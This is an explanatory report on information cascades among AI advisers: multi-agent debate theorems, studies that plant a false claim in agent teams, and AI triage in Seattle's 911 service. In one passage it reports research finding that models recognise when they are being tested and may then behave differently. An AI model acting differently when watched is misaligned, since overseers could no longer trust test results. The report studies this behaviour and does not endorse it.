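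In *Easier to Mislead than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that language models are more open to bad advice than to good, which could limit how much a model benefits from changing its mind easily. Hashemi and colleagues reported that wrong answers from peers increased harmful changes more than right answers increased helpful ones.

The levee example shows why this imbalance matters. Suppose adviser 2 reads one earlier post, and both advisers are independently right 70% of the time. Let a be the probability that a wrong post turns a correct adviser 2 wrong, and b the probability that a right post corrects a mistaken one. The change in adviser 2's accuracy is

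0.3 × 0.7 × b − 0.7 × 0.3 × a = 0.21 × (b − a)

In the 1992 model, a and b are both one half, so adviser 2's accuracy does not change. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, its accuracy falls from 70% to about 66%. If it instead reads the majority view of three blind answers, which is right 78% of the time, the same values of a and b leave its accuracy at almost exactly 70%. Copying the majority every time would raise it to 78%.

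### Do such effects survive a better experiment?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) argues that many reported effects of this kind come from the design of the experiments. It examines 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers against six requirements, including that agents really interact and can't tell what the experiment is about. Only 14 simulations met all six. Six leading models, given only the instructions, correctly guessed the purpose in 65% of cases, compared with about 51% for older models.

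One of the experiments it repeated was by Cho and colleagues. Instead of reading a line about how many peers chose each option, the model took part in a round-table discussion and had to work out the others' opinions from what they said. It switched less often than in the original design, where the odds of switching were 1.54 times as high. A rate of 48% in the original design, for instance, would fall to about 37% in the discussion. In some settings the effect disappeared.

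This is a serious objection to using models to simulate human society, since people seldom receive a tally of their friends' opinions. It matters less for AI advisers, because a shared log might show them such a tally. The finding that models recognise experiments is more troubling. Hansen and Lee's prompt begins by describing an experiment at a university laboratory, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during a flood.

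A model that can predict how people behave in an experiment may not behave the same way itself. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the direction of each result in 30 classic experiments, then had them play the participants. The best model scored 0.847 for predicting the results and 0.453 for reproducing them. An AI adviser could therefore explain cascade theory correctly and still fall into a cascade, or fail to follow others when it should.

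Learning from others can also fail when their actions carry little information. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a simulation in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product that takes time to arrive. Some know how good it is, and the rest can learn from what the earlier ones do. No model reproduced all the human results, partly because the informed consumers didn't always act on what they knew. This left the uninformed consumers little to learn from, however well they could reason.

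### Advisers built to be Bayesian

Designers could try to remove these irregularities by having a separate program weigh the evidence. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, describe an agent in which the language model acts as a sensor, reading a text and reducing it to a few simple outputs. A second component then applies Bayes' rule to those outputs and to the earlier agents' actions, and chooses what to do.

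Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a line of these agents forms an information cascade in finite time, whether the agents share none of their private observations or a limited number of them. The result extends Krishnamurthy's earlier work on networks of sensors.

The theorem applies to agents that correctly account for earlier actions, so it doesn't predict what an unmodified language model will do. Hansen and Lee's models avoided cascades by ignoring the trading history. Giving them a Bayesian component would make each one more accurate but bring the cascades back. Jain and Krishnamurthy therefore also work out how a central controller or incentives could delay the herding.

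### A direct test

The fixed-price trading game is the closest of these experiments to Anderson and Holt's urn experiment, but all four models it tested are now far behind the leading ones. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much contrary evidence the leading models of late 2026 need in the urn task before they abandon their own signal.

Such a test would put the conflicting results on one scale. A rational adviser switches when the odds against its signal pass 1:1, and the average person switches at about 2:1. A model that follows others too readily would switch below 1:1, when its own signal is still more likely to be right. The models in the trading game had no visible switching point.

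*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) refines the 1997 experiment on people by varying what they can see. It places them in groups of eight, with urns that contain six balls of one colour and four of the other. In some groups, members see only their own signals. In others, they also see the other members' earlier signals, or those signals together with the actions. The same comparison with language models would separate two abilities that the levee advisers need: combining evidence correctly when they can see it, and inferring it from what others did. The models should also give a blind answer in each round, and the test should vary how clear the private evidence is, from a stated accuracy of 60% to a picture that the model has to interpret.

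## How do errors spread through teams of language models?

The experiments described so far mostly asked a model for a single choice, but many teams of models exchange whole texts, either discussing one question over several rounds or passing work from one model to the next. Discussion usually takes the form of multi-agent debate. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and the majority answer after the last round wins. The obvious comparison is a plain vote on the first answers, without discussion.

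### Why debate may change nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain conditions, debate leaves the average agent no more likely to be right than before. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The numbers work like votes that the agent has already counted. Suppose each of nine agents starts with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one. (Formally, these weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws its answer probabilities.) Each agent then answers correctly 70% of the time. After reading a round of answers, it adds them to its weights:

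new weights = old weights + number of agents that gave each answer

Of the nine answers, 6.3 are right on average, so the expected belief in the right answer is

(7 + 6.3) / (10 + 9) = 0.70

If seven answers are right, the belief rises to 74%, and if only five are, it falls to 63%. These changes cancel out on average, so the belief is a martingale.

The proof needs a symmetry condition, which is that an agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. The agent can then expect the share of correct answers it reads to match the share already in its weights. The condition holds when all the agents start with the same belief and every agent reads all the others. It can fail when the agents are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours.

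A correct Bayesian's belief is also a martingale, but only when averaged over both possible states of the levee. If the levee will fail, the Bayesian's belief in failure should rise on average. After one alarm, for example, a second independent signal would raise it from 70% to 74% on average. Choi and colleagues hold the right answer fixed, and the agents' belief in it still doesn't rise on average. The agents draw their answers from a belief they already share, so by counting those answers they learn how the group tends to reply but nothing new about the question.

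Debate can make the final vote less accurate even when it is neutral for each agent. After one round, all nine agents hold the same revised belief, so their errors coincide more often. In the example, the vote is right 90% of the time before the debate and 88% after one round. If the agents start with weights of only 0.7 and 0.3, accuracy after one round falls to 83%, because agents with weakly held beliefs move further towards the first answers.

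This isn't a cascade in the sense of the 1992 model, because every agent can read all the first answers and no evidence is hidden. In the levee log, by contrast, readers can't infer later advisers' signals from their posts. An agent that counted the nine first answers correctly would adopt the majority view and be right 90% of the time.

### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy for two small models when every agent read all the others' answers.

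| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, plain vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Most of the benefit of using five agents thus came from counting their answers, and longer debates reduced that benefit. A neutral model can't easily explain one result that the averages hide. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and a plain vote 99%, but three rounds of discussion lowered the vote's accuracy to 67%.

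Debate did slightly better than voting on some tasks. On medical questions, agents with assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% for a plain vote. With a larger Qwen model, the two methods were nearly level on both tasks the researchers tried.

Choi and colleagues also tested a rule that made agents keep an answer once it was right. Qwen averaged 83% after five rounds, which shows how much debate could gain if agents corrected errors without abandoning correct answers. But applying this rule requires an answer key. In a practical substitute, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority. This improved on ordinary debate but averaged about 76% at best, just below the plain vote.

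### What would make debate beat a vote?

In the neutral model, wrong answers influence agents as strongly as right ones do. The replies to Choi and colleagues each give right answers some advantage.

One way is to weight answers by confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that this raises the average belief in the right answer if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. In the example with weights of 7 and 3, suppose each right answer counts as 1.2 votes and each wrong one as 0.8. One round then raises the average belief from 70% to about 74%. If the agents are more confident when they are wrong, so that right answers count as 0.8 votes and wrong ones as 1.2, it falls to about 66%.

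Language models often overstate their confidence, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to rate their confidence more accurately from 0 to 10 and to use each other's ratings. Across two models and eight test sets, this method beat a plain vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by one to five percentage points. But the models in the plain vote hadn't received this training. A control group trained to choose among answers without stating confidence came close to the confidence method in many comparisons and beat it in several, so the training itself may account for part of the gain.

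Zhu and colleagues also changed how a debate starts, by drawing ten answers and keeping the five that differed most from one another. This raised the probability that at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The debate is still a martingale, because the selection changes only the answers the agents start with. The selection also discards how often each answer came up, which is the information a vote uses.

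Agents can also check the arguments they read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a "private critique" to the model, an adjustment that each agent makes after examining the others' reasoning. If this critique favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's present belief does, the belief drifts upwards:

expected new belief = old belief + critique advantage / new total weight

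Suppose the critique counts as one vote, 90% of which goes to the right answer, while the agent's belief in that answer is 70%. The critique's advantage is 0.2 and the new total weight is 20 (the original 10, nine answers and one critique), so the belief rises by one percentage point. The total weight grows with every round, so later gains are smaller. Five rounds with the same advantage would add about three points in total. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve at first and then get worse.

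To strengthen the critique, they showed a model two of its own answers to a maths problem, usually conflicting ones, and rewarded it for reaching the correct solution. Before this training, five copies of Qwen3 8B averaged 54.2% in a plain vote and 53.6% after a round of debate. After it, they averaged 56.7% in the vote and 61.6% after debate. With a smaller model, debate still scored about one point lower than voting on one set of problems. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because an agent can find an error by working through the steps. A levee adviser that reads "the sensors show seepage" can't check that claim without the sensor data.

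Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that, under certain conditions, the outcome of a debate is more often right than the initial majority. They assume that each answer depends on a "latent concept", roughly a way of understanding the question, and that the right concept makes right answers more likely. Agents treat one another's responses as evidence about which concept is right. The proof also requires that the responses be independent of one another given the concept, and that at least one first response fit the right concept better than any other concept.

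The independence assumption is the most doubtful. Hu and colleagues concede that it may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases, and agents in a debate read one another's answers. Starting with one correct response also helps less than it may seem to. Their theorem on the spread of correct reasoning only compares a set of responses that contains a correct one with a set that contains none. Under the same update rule, an agent that reads two right answers and seven equally persuasive wrong ones will still move towards the wrong answer, unless the question itself strongly favours the right one.

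The experiments used seven agents and up to ten rounds. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored about one to four points higher after debate than in a plain vote on all six tasks. But Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on a set of reasoning problems. In one test of how well models judge answers, the groups tended to become all right or all wrong within two rounds. A duty officer who saw only the final answers would therefore see near-unanimity whether the group was right or wrong.

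| Theory | What an agent takes from another's answer | Deciding assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | One vote, whether right or wrong | Its belief equals the average belief of those it reads | The average agent doesn't improve |
| Zhu and colleagues | A vote weighted by confidence | Agents are more confident when right | Belief in the right answer rises |
| Liu and colleagues | One vote, plus the result of its own critique | The critique favours the right answer more than its belief does | Belief rises, by less each round |
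| Hu and colleagues | Evidence about how to understand the question | Responses are independent given that understanding, and at least one starts from the right one | Debate beats the first vote |

The theorems don't contradict one another, since each starts from different assumptions. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, conclude that a system should debate only when correction is likely. In their design, a lead agent consults others one at a time, and only when its own answer looks uncertain. They prove that the gain in accuracy is at least the share of uncertain cases multiplied by the probability that a consulted agent has a correct seed and by the improvement that such a seed brings. If those figures were 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain would be at least 3 points. The proof assumes that reading a correct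 seed helps. It also assumes that when no agent supplies one, the leader does no worse than its first answer, which may not be true of susceptible models.

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the latent-concept model to reach a similar conclusion, that varied answers can strengthen a correct idea but correlated ones can entrench a shared misconception. The common-source probability c therefore also matters when the levee advisers debate, because nine agents that all relied on the jammed gauge can give one another convincing arguments for the wrong answer.

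### How one false statement reaches everyone

In a debate, all the agents work on the same question, but many systems divide the work, so a later agent depends on information it can't get for itself. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in such systems and tracked it from agent to agent. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. They counted an agent as having adopted the notice if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it rejected it.

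Xie and colleagues tested six widely used software frameworks for teams of agents. In five, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams that included a reviewer. They call it false consensus when the share of agents holding the error passes a set threshold and stays above it. In a chain, where each agent hands its work to the next, the error spread one agent at a time. In a star, where all messages go through a central agent, it reached every agent as soon as the central one accepted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly all of them within three steps.

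In both star-shaped systems, an error that started at the centre reached every agent, while one that started at an outer agent reached an average of only 10% of agents in one system and 16% in the other. A levee system in which one agent summarises all the reports has the same weak point.

None of this is a cascade in the 1992 sense, because the agents had no evidence of their own about the data source to override. They passed on a false statement, as the levee advisers did with the misheard call about Mill Road. The design may also overstate how easily agents adopt false claims, because agents are supposed to trust their instructions. In later tests, Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message. It seldom reached the final result, although it did in 47% of runs for one combination of framework and task.

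Xie and colleagues also measured what happens when a correction comes late. On average, one round of contaminated work came before a correction at step 2, and nearly four came before a correction at step 6. They call this "consensus inertia", but the measure counts only the errors that had accumulated before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if the agents accepted every correction immediately.

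To stop the spread, they placed a checking program between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It blocks claims that contradict the record and sends them back for revision. For claims that it can neither confirm nor reject, the operator chooses how much checking to pay for. The table gives averages from tests with planted claims in three frameworks. (Tokens are the units of text that a model processes.)

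| Method | Final result free of the planted claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per such result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Program passes on uncertain claims with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Program checks uncertain claims from central agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Program checks all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

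Detecting an error barely helped unless the program could also stop it. In a separate test of the strictest setting, without blocking or revision, only 3% of final results were free of the planted claim. That was about the same as with no protection, though the system used nearly five times as many tokens. The results also depend on having something to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base for this, but a city in the middle of a flood may have no confirmed record of what is happening at Mill Road.

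### When errors fade along a chain

Errors don't always grow as text moves from model to model. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten general topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original request and everything earlier agents had written, then wrote a new version. The researchers divided each version into individual claims and scored each from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using a list of reference facts and a language model as judge.

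In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Jamshidi and colleagues call the ratio of the last score to the first, 0.644, the amplification factor, and a value below 1 means that errors faded. But factual accuracy fell slightly too, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have removed or softened doubtful claims and lost some correct details with them, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that they corrected the errors.

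Jamshidi and colleagues describe the process with a simple equation:

next score = α × previous score + contribution of the request

If α is below 1, old errors fade, but an unclear request keeps adding new ones. With α = 0.6 and a contribution of 0.1, for example, a score of 0.42 would fall to 0.35, then 0.31, and settle at 0.25. At that point, extra agents would add delay without removing the remaining errors.

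The different topics probably explain much of the contrast with Xie and colleagues' results. A model can correct a false sentence about photosynthesis because it learned about photosynthesis in training, but an agent usually has no such knowledge to correct a false claim about a change of data source. In a flood, an adviser may therefore correct a colleague's mistake about how levees fail but pass on a mistake about where a particular levee is leaking.

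The agents in these chains had their own knowledge, so a cascade in the 1992 sense was possible. But scores for successive texts can't establish that one occurred. That would require an answer from each agent before it saw the others' texts. On average, the number of unsupported claims fell along the chains.

### When agents ignore their own evidence

Tool results are closer to private signals, because an agent that runs a search, a calculation or a sensor query may learn something the others don't know. According to *Understanding Communication Failures* (2026), agents are 2.79 times as likely as usual to ignore a tool result after the group has reached a premature consensus. For instance, if agents normally ignored 5% of their tool results, they would ignore about 14% after such a consensus.

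This is the finding on teams that comes closest to the original definition of a cascade, because the agent has evidence and doesn't use it. But the ratio alone doesn't establish that a cascade occurred.

Difficult tasks or a weak model could produce both early agreement and ignored tool results. An agent may also overlook a tool result in a long conversation without weighing it against the other agents' views. A researcher could separate these explanations by replaying the same conversation with the tool result reversed, and then again with the other agents' agreement removed.

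### Predicting the spread from one agent

Every change of model, prompt or network means testing the whole team again. It would take less work to measure how readily one agent adopts an error from the others and calculate the spread from that.

The equation that Xie and colleagues fitted to their data shows what such a measurement would have to cover. If β is the probability that one message persuades an agent to adopt an error, and m of the agents it reads have adopted it, then

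probability of adopting the error = 1 − (1 − β)^m

The estimated β for the mesh was 0.37. At that value, one source would persuade an agent 37% of the time, two sources 60% and four sources 84%. A test with a single message would miss most of this effect. The equation treats each repetition as a fresh chance to persuade, even if all four messages come from the same mistaken judgement. It therefore includes double counting, and it fitted the behaviour of these teams well.

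Xie and colleagues derive an early warning from the same model. An error should grow at first if

β × spectral radius > recovery rate

The spectral radius measures how strongly a network feeds messages back into itself. For nine agents that all read one another, it is 8. With β = 0.37, β times the spectral radius is about 3, well above the estimated rate at which agents in the mesh dropped the error (0.025 per step), so the error should spread quickly.

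But the criterion does not flag the levee log as risky. Advisers there read only earlier posts, so there is no feedback and the spectral radius is zero, however persuasive each post is. An error in the first post can still reach all the other advisers. If each adviser read only the previous post and nobody corrected the error, it would have about a 51% chance of passing through all eight handovers, based on the estimate for chains of β = 0.92. If everyone read the whole log, the error would almost certainly reach the ninth adviser. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

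Measuring β on a single agent could help researchers predict how far a false statement will spread. They can't use it to predict a cascade in the 1992 sense, because β describes agents that have no evidence against the statement. To predict a cascade, they would need to measure the adviser's switching point, as in the urn test. If an adviser stops using its own signal only after three matching posts, a line of identical advisers can't enter a cascade before the fourth one posts.

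## Do emergency services have the conditions for a cascade?

A city needs to know its advisers' switching point only if those advisers judge the same question in turn, see earlier recommendations and each have some evidence of their own. Each of these conditions holds in some emergency service, but no publicly described service meets all three with AI advisers alone. The closest match is in Seattle, where an AI system makes the first recommendation on a medical call and people make the next two decisions.

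### What emergency services use AI for

The most recent figures are from December 2026. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 emergency call centres in the United States are using, piloting or evaluating AI. A centre that runs AI on every call counts the same as one that is still comparing products. The 740 emergency communications professionals in the survey thought AI should start with routine work such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. These opinions don't show how many centres use AI for each task.

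Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* gives figures by task from an earlier survey. That survey also has a 42% figure, but it refers to centres that didn't yet use AI and were interested in doing so. Of the centres that had adopted AI, one in four used it for real-time transcription and 19% for translation. Only 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants, so the task most like the levee advisers' work was the rarest of the three. Still, 49% of respondents said automated triage would greatly relieve their workload.

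Many of the systems in use only support a person. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, an AI assistant called CORA listens to emergency calls without speaking to the caller. The centre's director says in FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* that CORA's job is to tick off the details the dispatcher has collected. CORA recommends nothing about the emergency itself, so a later adviser has no recommendation to copy.

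CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes wildfire sensors that alert 911 staff and can also send thermal photographs. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software detects keywords in calls and alerts a supervisor, who can listen live. In both cases a person can check the raw evidence behind the alert, which the one-word levee log doesn't allow. Some agencies also pair microphones that detect gunshots with cameras that read licence plates. The two devices collect separate evidence about the same incident, but one reports whether there was a shot and the other reports which cars were nearby, so neither can simply repeat the other's report.

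Flood and storm forecasters can already consult several AI weather models. These models tend to make the same errors because they were trained on much the same data. Teams of language models that coordinate a whole disaster response still exist only as prototypes and simulations, such as the five agents in *Agent-Native Applications*.

Call centres may also acquire a common source of error through their protocols, the scripted questions that call-takers ask. APCO International, an association of emergency communications professionals, is bringing its protocols into GovWorx's AI assistant, according to the association's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*. A flaw in a protocol would then affect every centre that uses the assistant. Printed protocols already cause correlated errors in the same way, because everyone who follows one shares its flaws.

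### Seattle's nurse line

Software from the Danish company Corti listens to all medical calls to the Seattle Fire Department, and since December 2023 it has prompted dispatchers during the calls. When a call seems minor, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reported in June that the department confirmed this only after a newspaper asked. Dispatchers make the decision, and the department doesn't penalise them for ignoring a prompt. The nurse can give advice, arrange a video consultation, send the caller to a clinic by car or order an ambulance after all.

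The software, the dispatcher and the nurse therefore assess in turn whether the caller needs an ambulance. The dispatcher sees the software's recommendation, and the nurse knows that the dispatcher considered the call minor. The nurse is in the same position as adviser 3 in the levee example.

Under the levee example's assumptions of even odds, 70% accuracy and coin tosses, the transfer makes the problem 75% likely to be minor. That probability falls to 57% if the caller sounds seriously ill to the nurse. A nurse who only wanted to be right more often than not would still treat the problem as minor, which would complete the cascade.

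But a missed emergency is worse than a wasted ambulance trip. With a 57% probability that the call is not an emergency, the nurse should send an ambulance if a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wasted trip. A nurse who mistakes the transfer for two independent opinions would put that probability at 70%, which raises the threshold to about 2.3 times. In this example, even that nurse should usually send the ambulance, unless the nurse line gives its staff a reason not to. Nobody has published the real accuracies, and they could change this result.

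The software and the dispatcher also rely on the same call. They may interpret it differently, but both will miss any symptom the caller leaves out, and only the nurse's conversation can add new evidence.

Data from Seattle offer some evidence on whether dispatchers copy the software. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected this to 32%, which is still a large change, though a before-and-after figure can't show that the prompts caused all of it. The medical director had also hoped that dispatchers would start using the nurse line at similar rates, but Beekman reports that they didn't. If every dispatcher had followed the prompts, their rates should have converged, so the remaining differences are modest evidence that dispatchers still used their own judgement.

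It is harder to tell whether the additional transfers were right. In June the department had no figures to share on how the AI affected callers. It doesn't track how long people wait for ambulances that the nurses order, because a contract change in 2022 exempted those ambulances from the city's time standards. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the fire chief told the City Council in September that such calls are "now out of our system". The city is therefore unlikely to record the mistake if the software and the dispatcher wrongly treat a serious call as minor. The rare-emergency calculation showed that a city must count such errors separately.

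The dispute is also about how the system was introduced. In 2019 a technology officer in the city government sent the department a memo warning of equity risks, including bias related to accents, disabilities and race. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* says that little apparently came of her recommendations. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that experts now want the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. According to Seattle IT, the city formed its workgroup for reviewing AI projects in late 2025. The first live prompts had come two years earlier. The fire chief told the council that dispatchers remain in control, and officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the program.

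### One call, from the caller to the hospital

If the dispatcher sends an ambulance, the crew may use a second Corti product, an app that transcribes what patients and ambulance crews say to each other. In August 2026 the Seattle Fire Department planned to begin a pilot of the app lasting at least six months. The department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes each step of the pilot. The table combines these steps with the live prompts to show what could happen to one call.

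| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the next step may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live prompt | The caller's voice | A message on the screen, or none | Nothing, since the dispatcher hears the same call |
| Dispatch | The caller's voice and any prompt | An ambulance and a written record of the call | The caller's voice, and whether a prompt affected the decision |
| Visit to the patient | The dispatch record and the patient | Handwritten notes and an AI transcript | The sound of the conversation, which the app doesn't keep |
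| Summary | The transcript, after corrections | Medical details in a fixed template | Anything the template has no place for |
| Patient record | Text that the crew member pastes in | A record that the hospital can read | The transcript |
| Hospital | The record and the patient | A triage decision | |

One AI system produces the transcript, and another, a language model, picks out details from it such as blood pressure, medicines and the main complaint. A crew member corrects the transcript before this step and checks the details afterwards. The language model links each detail to the passage it came from, so the crew member can see whether the patient said it. Because the first system transcribes speech and the second sorts the transcript, they don't judge the same question. A mistake passed from one to the other would spread as a false statement, not as an information cascade.

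The assessment counts several human checks as safeguards, but the same crew member could make all of them. The checks are also partly circular, because the department wants the transcript to validate the handwritten notes but treats the notes as the "source of truth" for correcting the transcript. Suppose the app correctly transcribes a dose as 15 milligrams, but the crew member has written 50 and changes the transcript to match. The notes and the transcript now agree, but their agreement adds no evidence because both figures come from the same mistake. If the crew member instead corrects the notes to match a faulty transcript, both records will contain the software's mistake, and their agreement will again add no evidence.

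The pilot doesn't include a recording, so nobody could settle the matter later by listening again. But emergency services have long recorded the original 911 calls, so an investigator could compare the audio with how the dispatcher and the software interpreted it.

Hospital staff can still examine the patient, who is the best source of evidence. They can correct a wrong entry in the record by repeating a blood pressure reading or asking about a medicine. They are less likely to be able to correct a wrong account of what happened at the scene, especially if the patient is unconscious. If the nurse line doesn't send an ambulance, the caller may not be examined by anyone, so the most dangerous mistakes in this chain are probably those made before the ambulance leaves.

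Both products come from the same company. If they also share speech-recognition software, which the assessment doesn't establish, an accent that causes errors in the live prompts could also cause errors in the transcript. Because these errors would appear in two records, they would look like separate evidence.

| Condition for a cascade | Nurse-line decision | Ambulance record |
|---|---|---|
| Several advisers judge one question | One AI system and two people | No, each step does a different job |
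| They decide in turn | Yes | Yes |
| Later ones see earlier outputs | Yes, though the nurse may see only the transfer | Yes |
| Each has some evidence of its own | The nurse does, but the software and the dispatcher hear the same call | The crew does, but the language model has only the transcript |

A hospital could lengthen the sequence of advisers by adding software that reads the ambulance record and recommends how urgently to treat the patient. That software might mistake the pasted text for a crew member's direct observation. The assessment describes no such system, and the pilot excludes any automatic connection between Corti's app and the patient record.

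### Do people follow AI advice too much or too little?

The last person in the sequence can break a cascade only by giving the advice its proper weight. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg et al., 2021) reports the best-known test of this in emergency dispatch, a randomised trial in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. The trial tested a much older kind of software, but randomised trials on live emergency calls remain rare.

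A machine-learning model analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers received an alert for a random half of the flagged calls and followed the usual procedure without an alert for the rest. Later records confirmed 654 cardiac arrests among the flagged calls. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these when they had an alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

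The model had flagged all 318 arrests in the alert group, and dispatchers still missed 22 of them. These misses don't necessarily show under-reliance, because there were about seven false alerts for every real one, which gave dispatchers good reason not to treat an alert as proof. A dispatcher with no other information should follow such an alert only if missing an arrest is more than seven times as bad as treating another call as an arrest. That is a reasonable view of cardiac arrest, but the dispatchers also had information from the caller.

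The alerts may also have made little difference because the model and the dispatchers tended to recognise the same cases. Without alerts, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all confirmed arrests, compared with 90.5% of those that the model had flagged. If the two groups of calls are comparable, dispatchers did much worse on the arrests that the model missed. The model alone recognised 85.0% of arrests, more than the dispatchers did, but its alerts add less when both miss arrests because the same callers are hard to understand.

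Clinicians in another experiment followed bad advice too readily. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written descriptions. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Explaining how the biased model had reached its answer didn't reliably protect clinicians from its errors. No real patient was at risk, so clinicians may take more care at work.

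These results don't support a general rule that people trust AI too much or too little. The Copenhagen dispatchers had a live caller and received mostly false alerts, while the clinicians had a written case and a diagnosis that looked plausible. The levee duty officer's situation is closer to the clinicians', because she can see only a log. In Seattle, dispatchers speak to the caller, but the city rarely learns how transferred cases end, so dispatchers get little feedback from which to learn when to distrust a prompt.

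### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats some emergency systems as high-risk. Its list covers AI meant to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", to dispatch emergency services or set priorities among them, and to triage patients in emergency healthcare. A system like Seattle's live prompts would probably fall within this list if a European service used it. The levee's call-triage adviser would too, but the list doesn't obviously include an adviser that forecasts the river. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and the maker of a transcription app might rely on this exemption.

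The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to let people oversee and override them. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement addresses the last person in the line, but it doesn't require anyone to tell that person whether several recommendations rest on the same evidence.

The Act's rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Their developers must reduce the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Such a loop would arise if a triage system learned from dispatchers' past decisions and some of those decisions had followed its own prompts. Its earlier advice would then count as evidence that the advice was right. Seattle's calls have helped to train Corti's software for the fire department, but Beekman doesn't say whether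 the dispatchers' decisions were used as the correct answers.

Nine advisers that read a shared log could form a cascade without any of them learning between cases, so the rule on feedback loops wouldn't cover them. They might fall under a more general provision, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. It is unclear how regulators would apply that provision to advisers from nine companies, since each company could show that its own product works correctly.

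These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category of systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so anyone who has to comply should check the current consolidated text. The 2024 version also gives public authorities until August 2030 for many high-risk systems already in use. None of this binds Seattle, though a European company selling the same product at home would have to comply there.

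### Has it happened in a real emergency?

There is no known case of a cascade among AI advisers leading to the wrong decision in an emergency. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because identifying one would require knowing what each adviser recommended, what evidence it had and what it would have recommended alone. Seattle's records wouldn't even show how long a diverted caller had waited. Emergency services also seldom have more than one AI adviser on a question.

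A 2022 case in Seattle has some features of a cascade but didn't involve the live AI prompts, which began in 2023. A 71-year-old woman waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. Beekman reports that she called 911 again several times and later died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit the ambulance company settled. Her case would resemble a cascade if the people who took her later calls had deferred to the first decision despite what she told them, but a shortage of ambulances could have caused the same wait.

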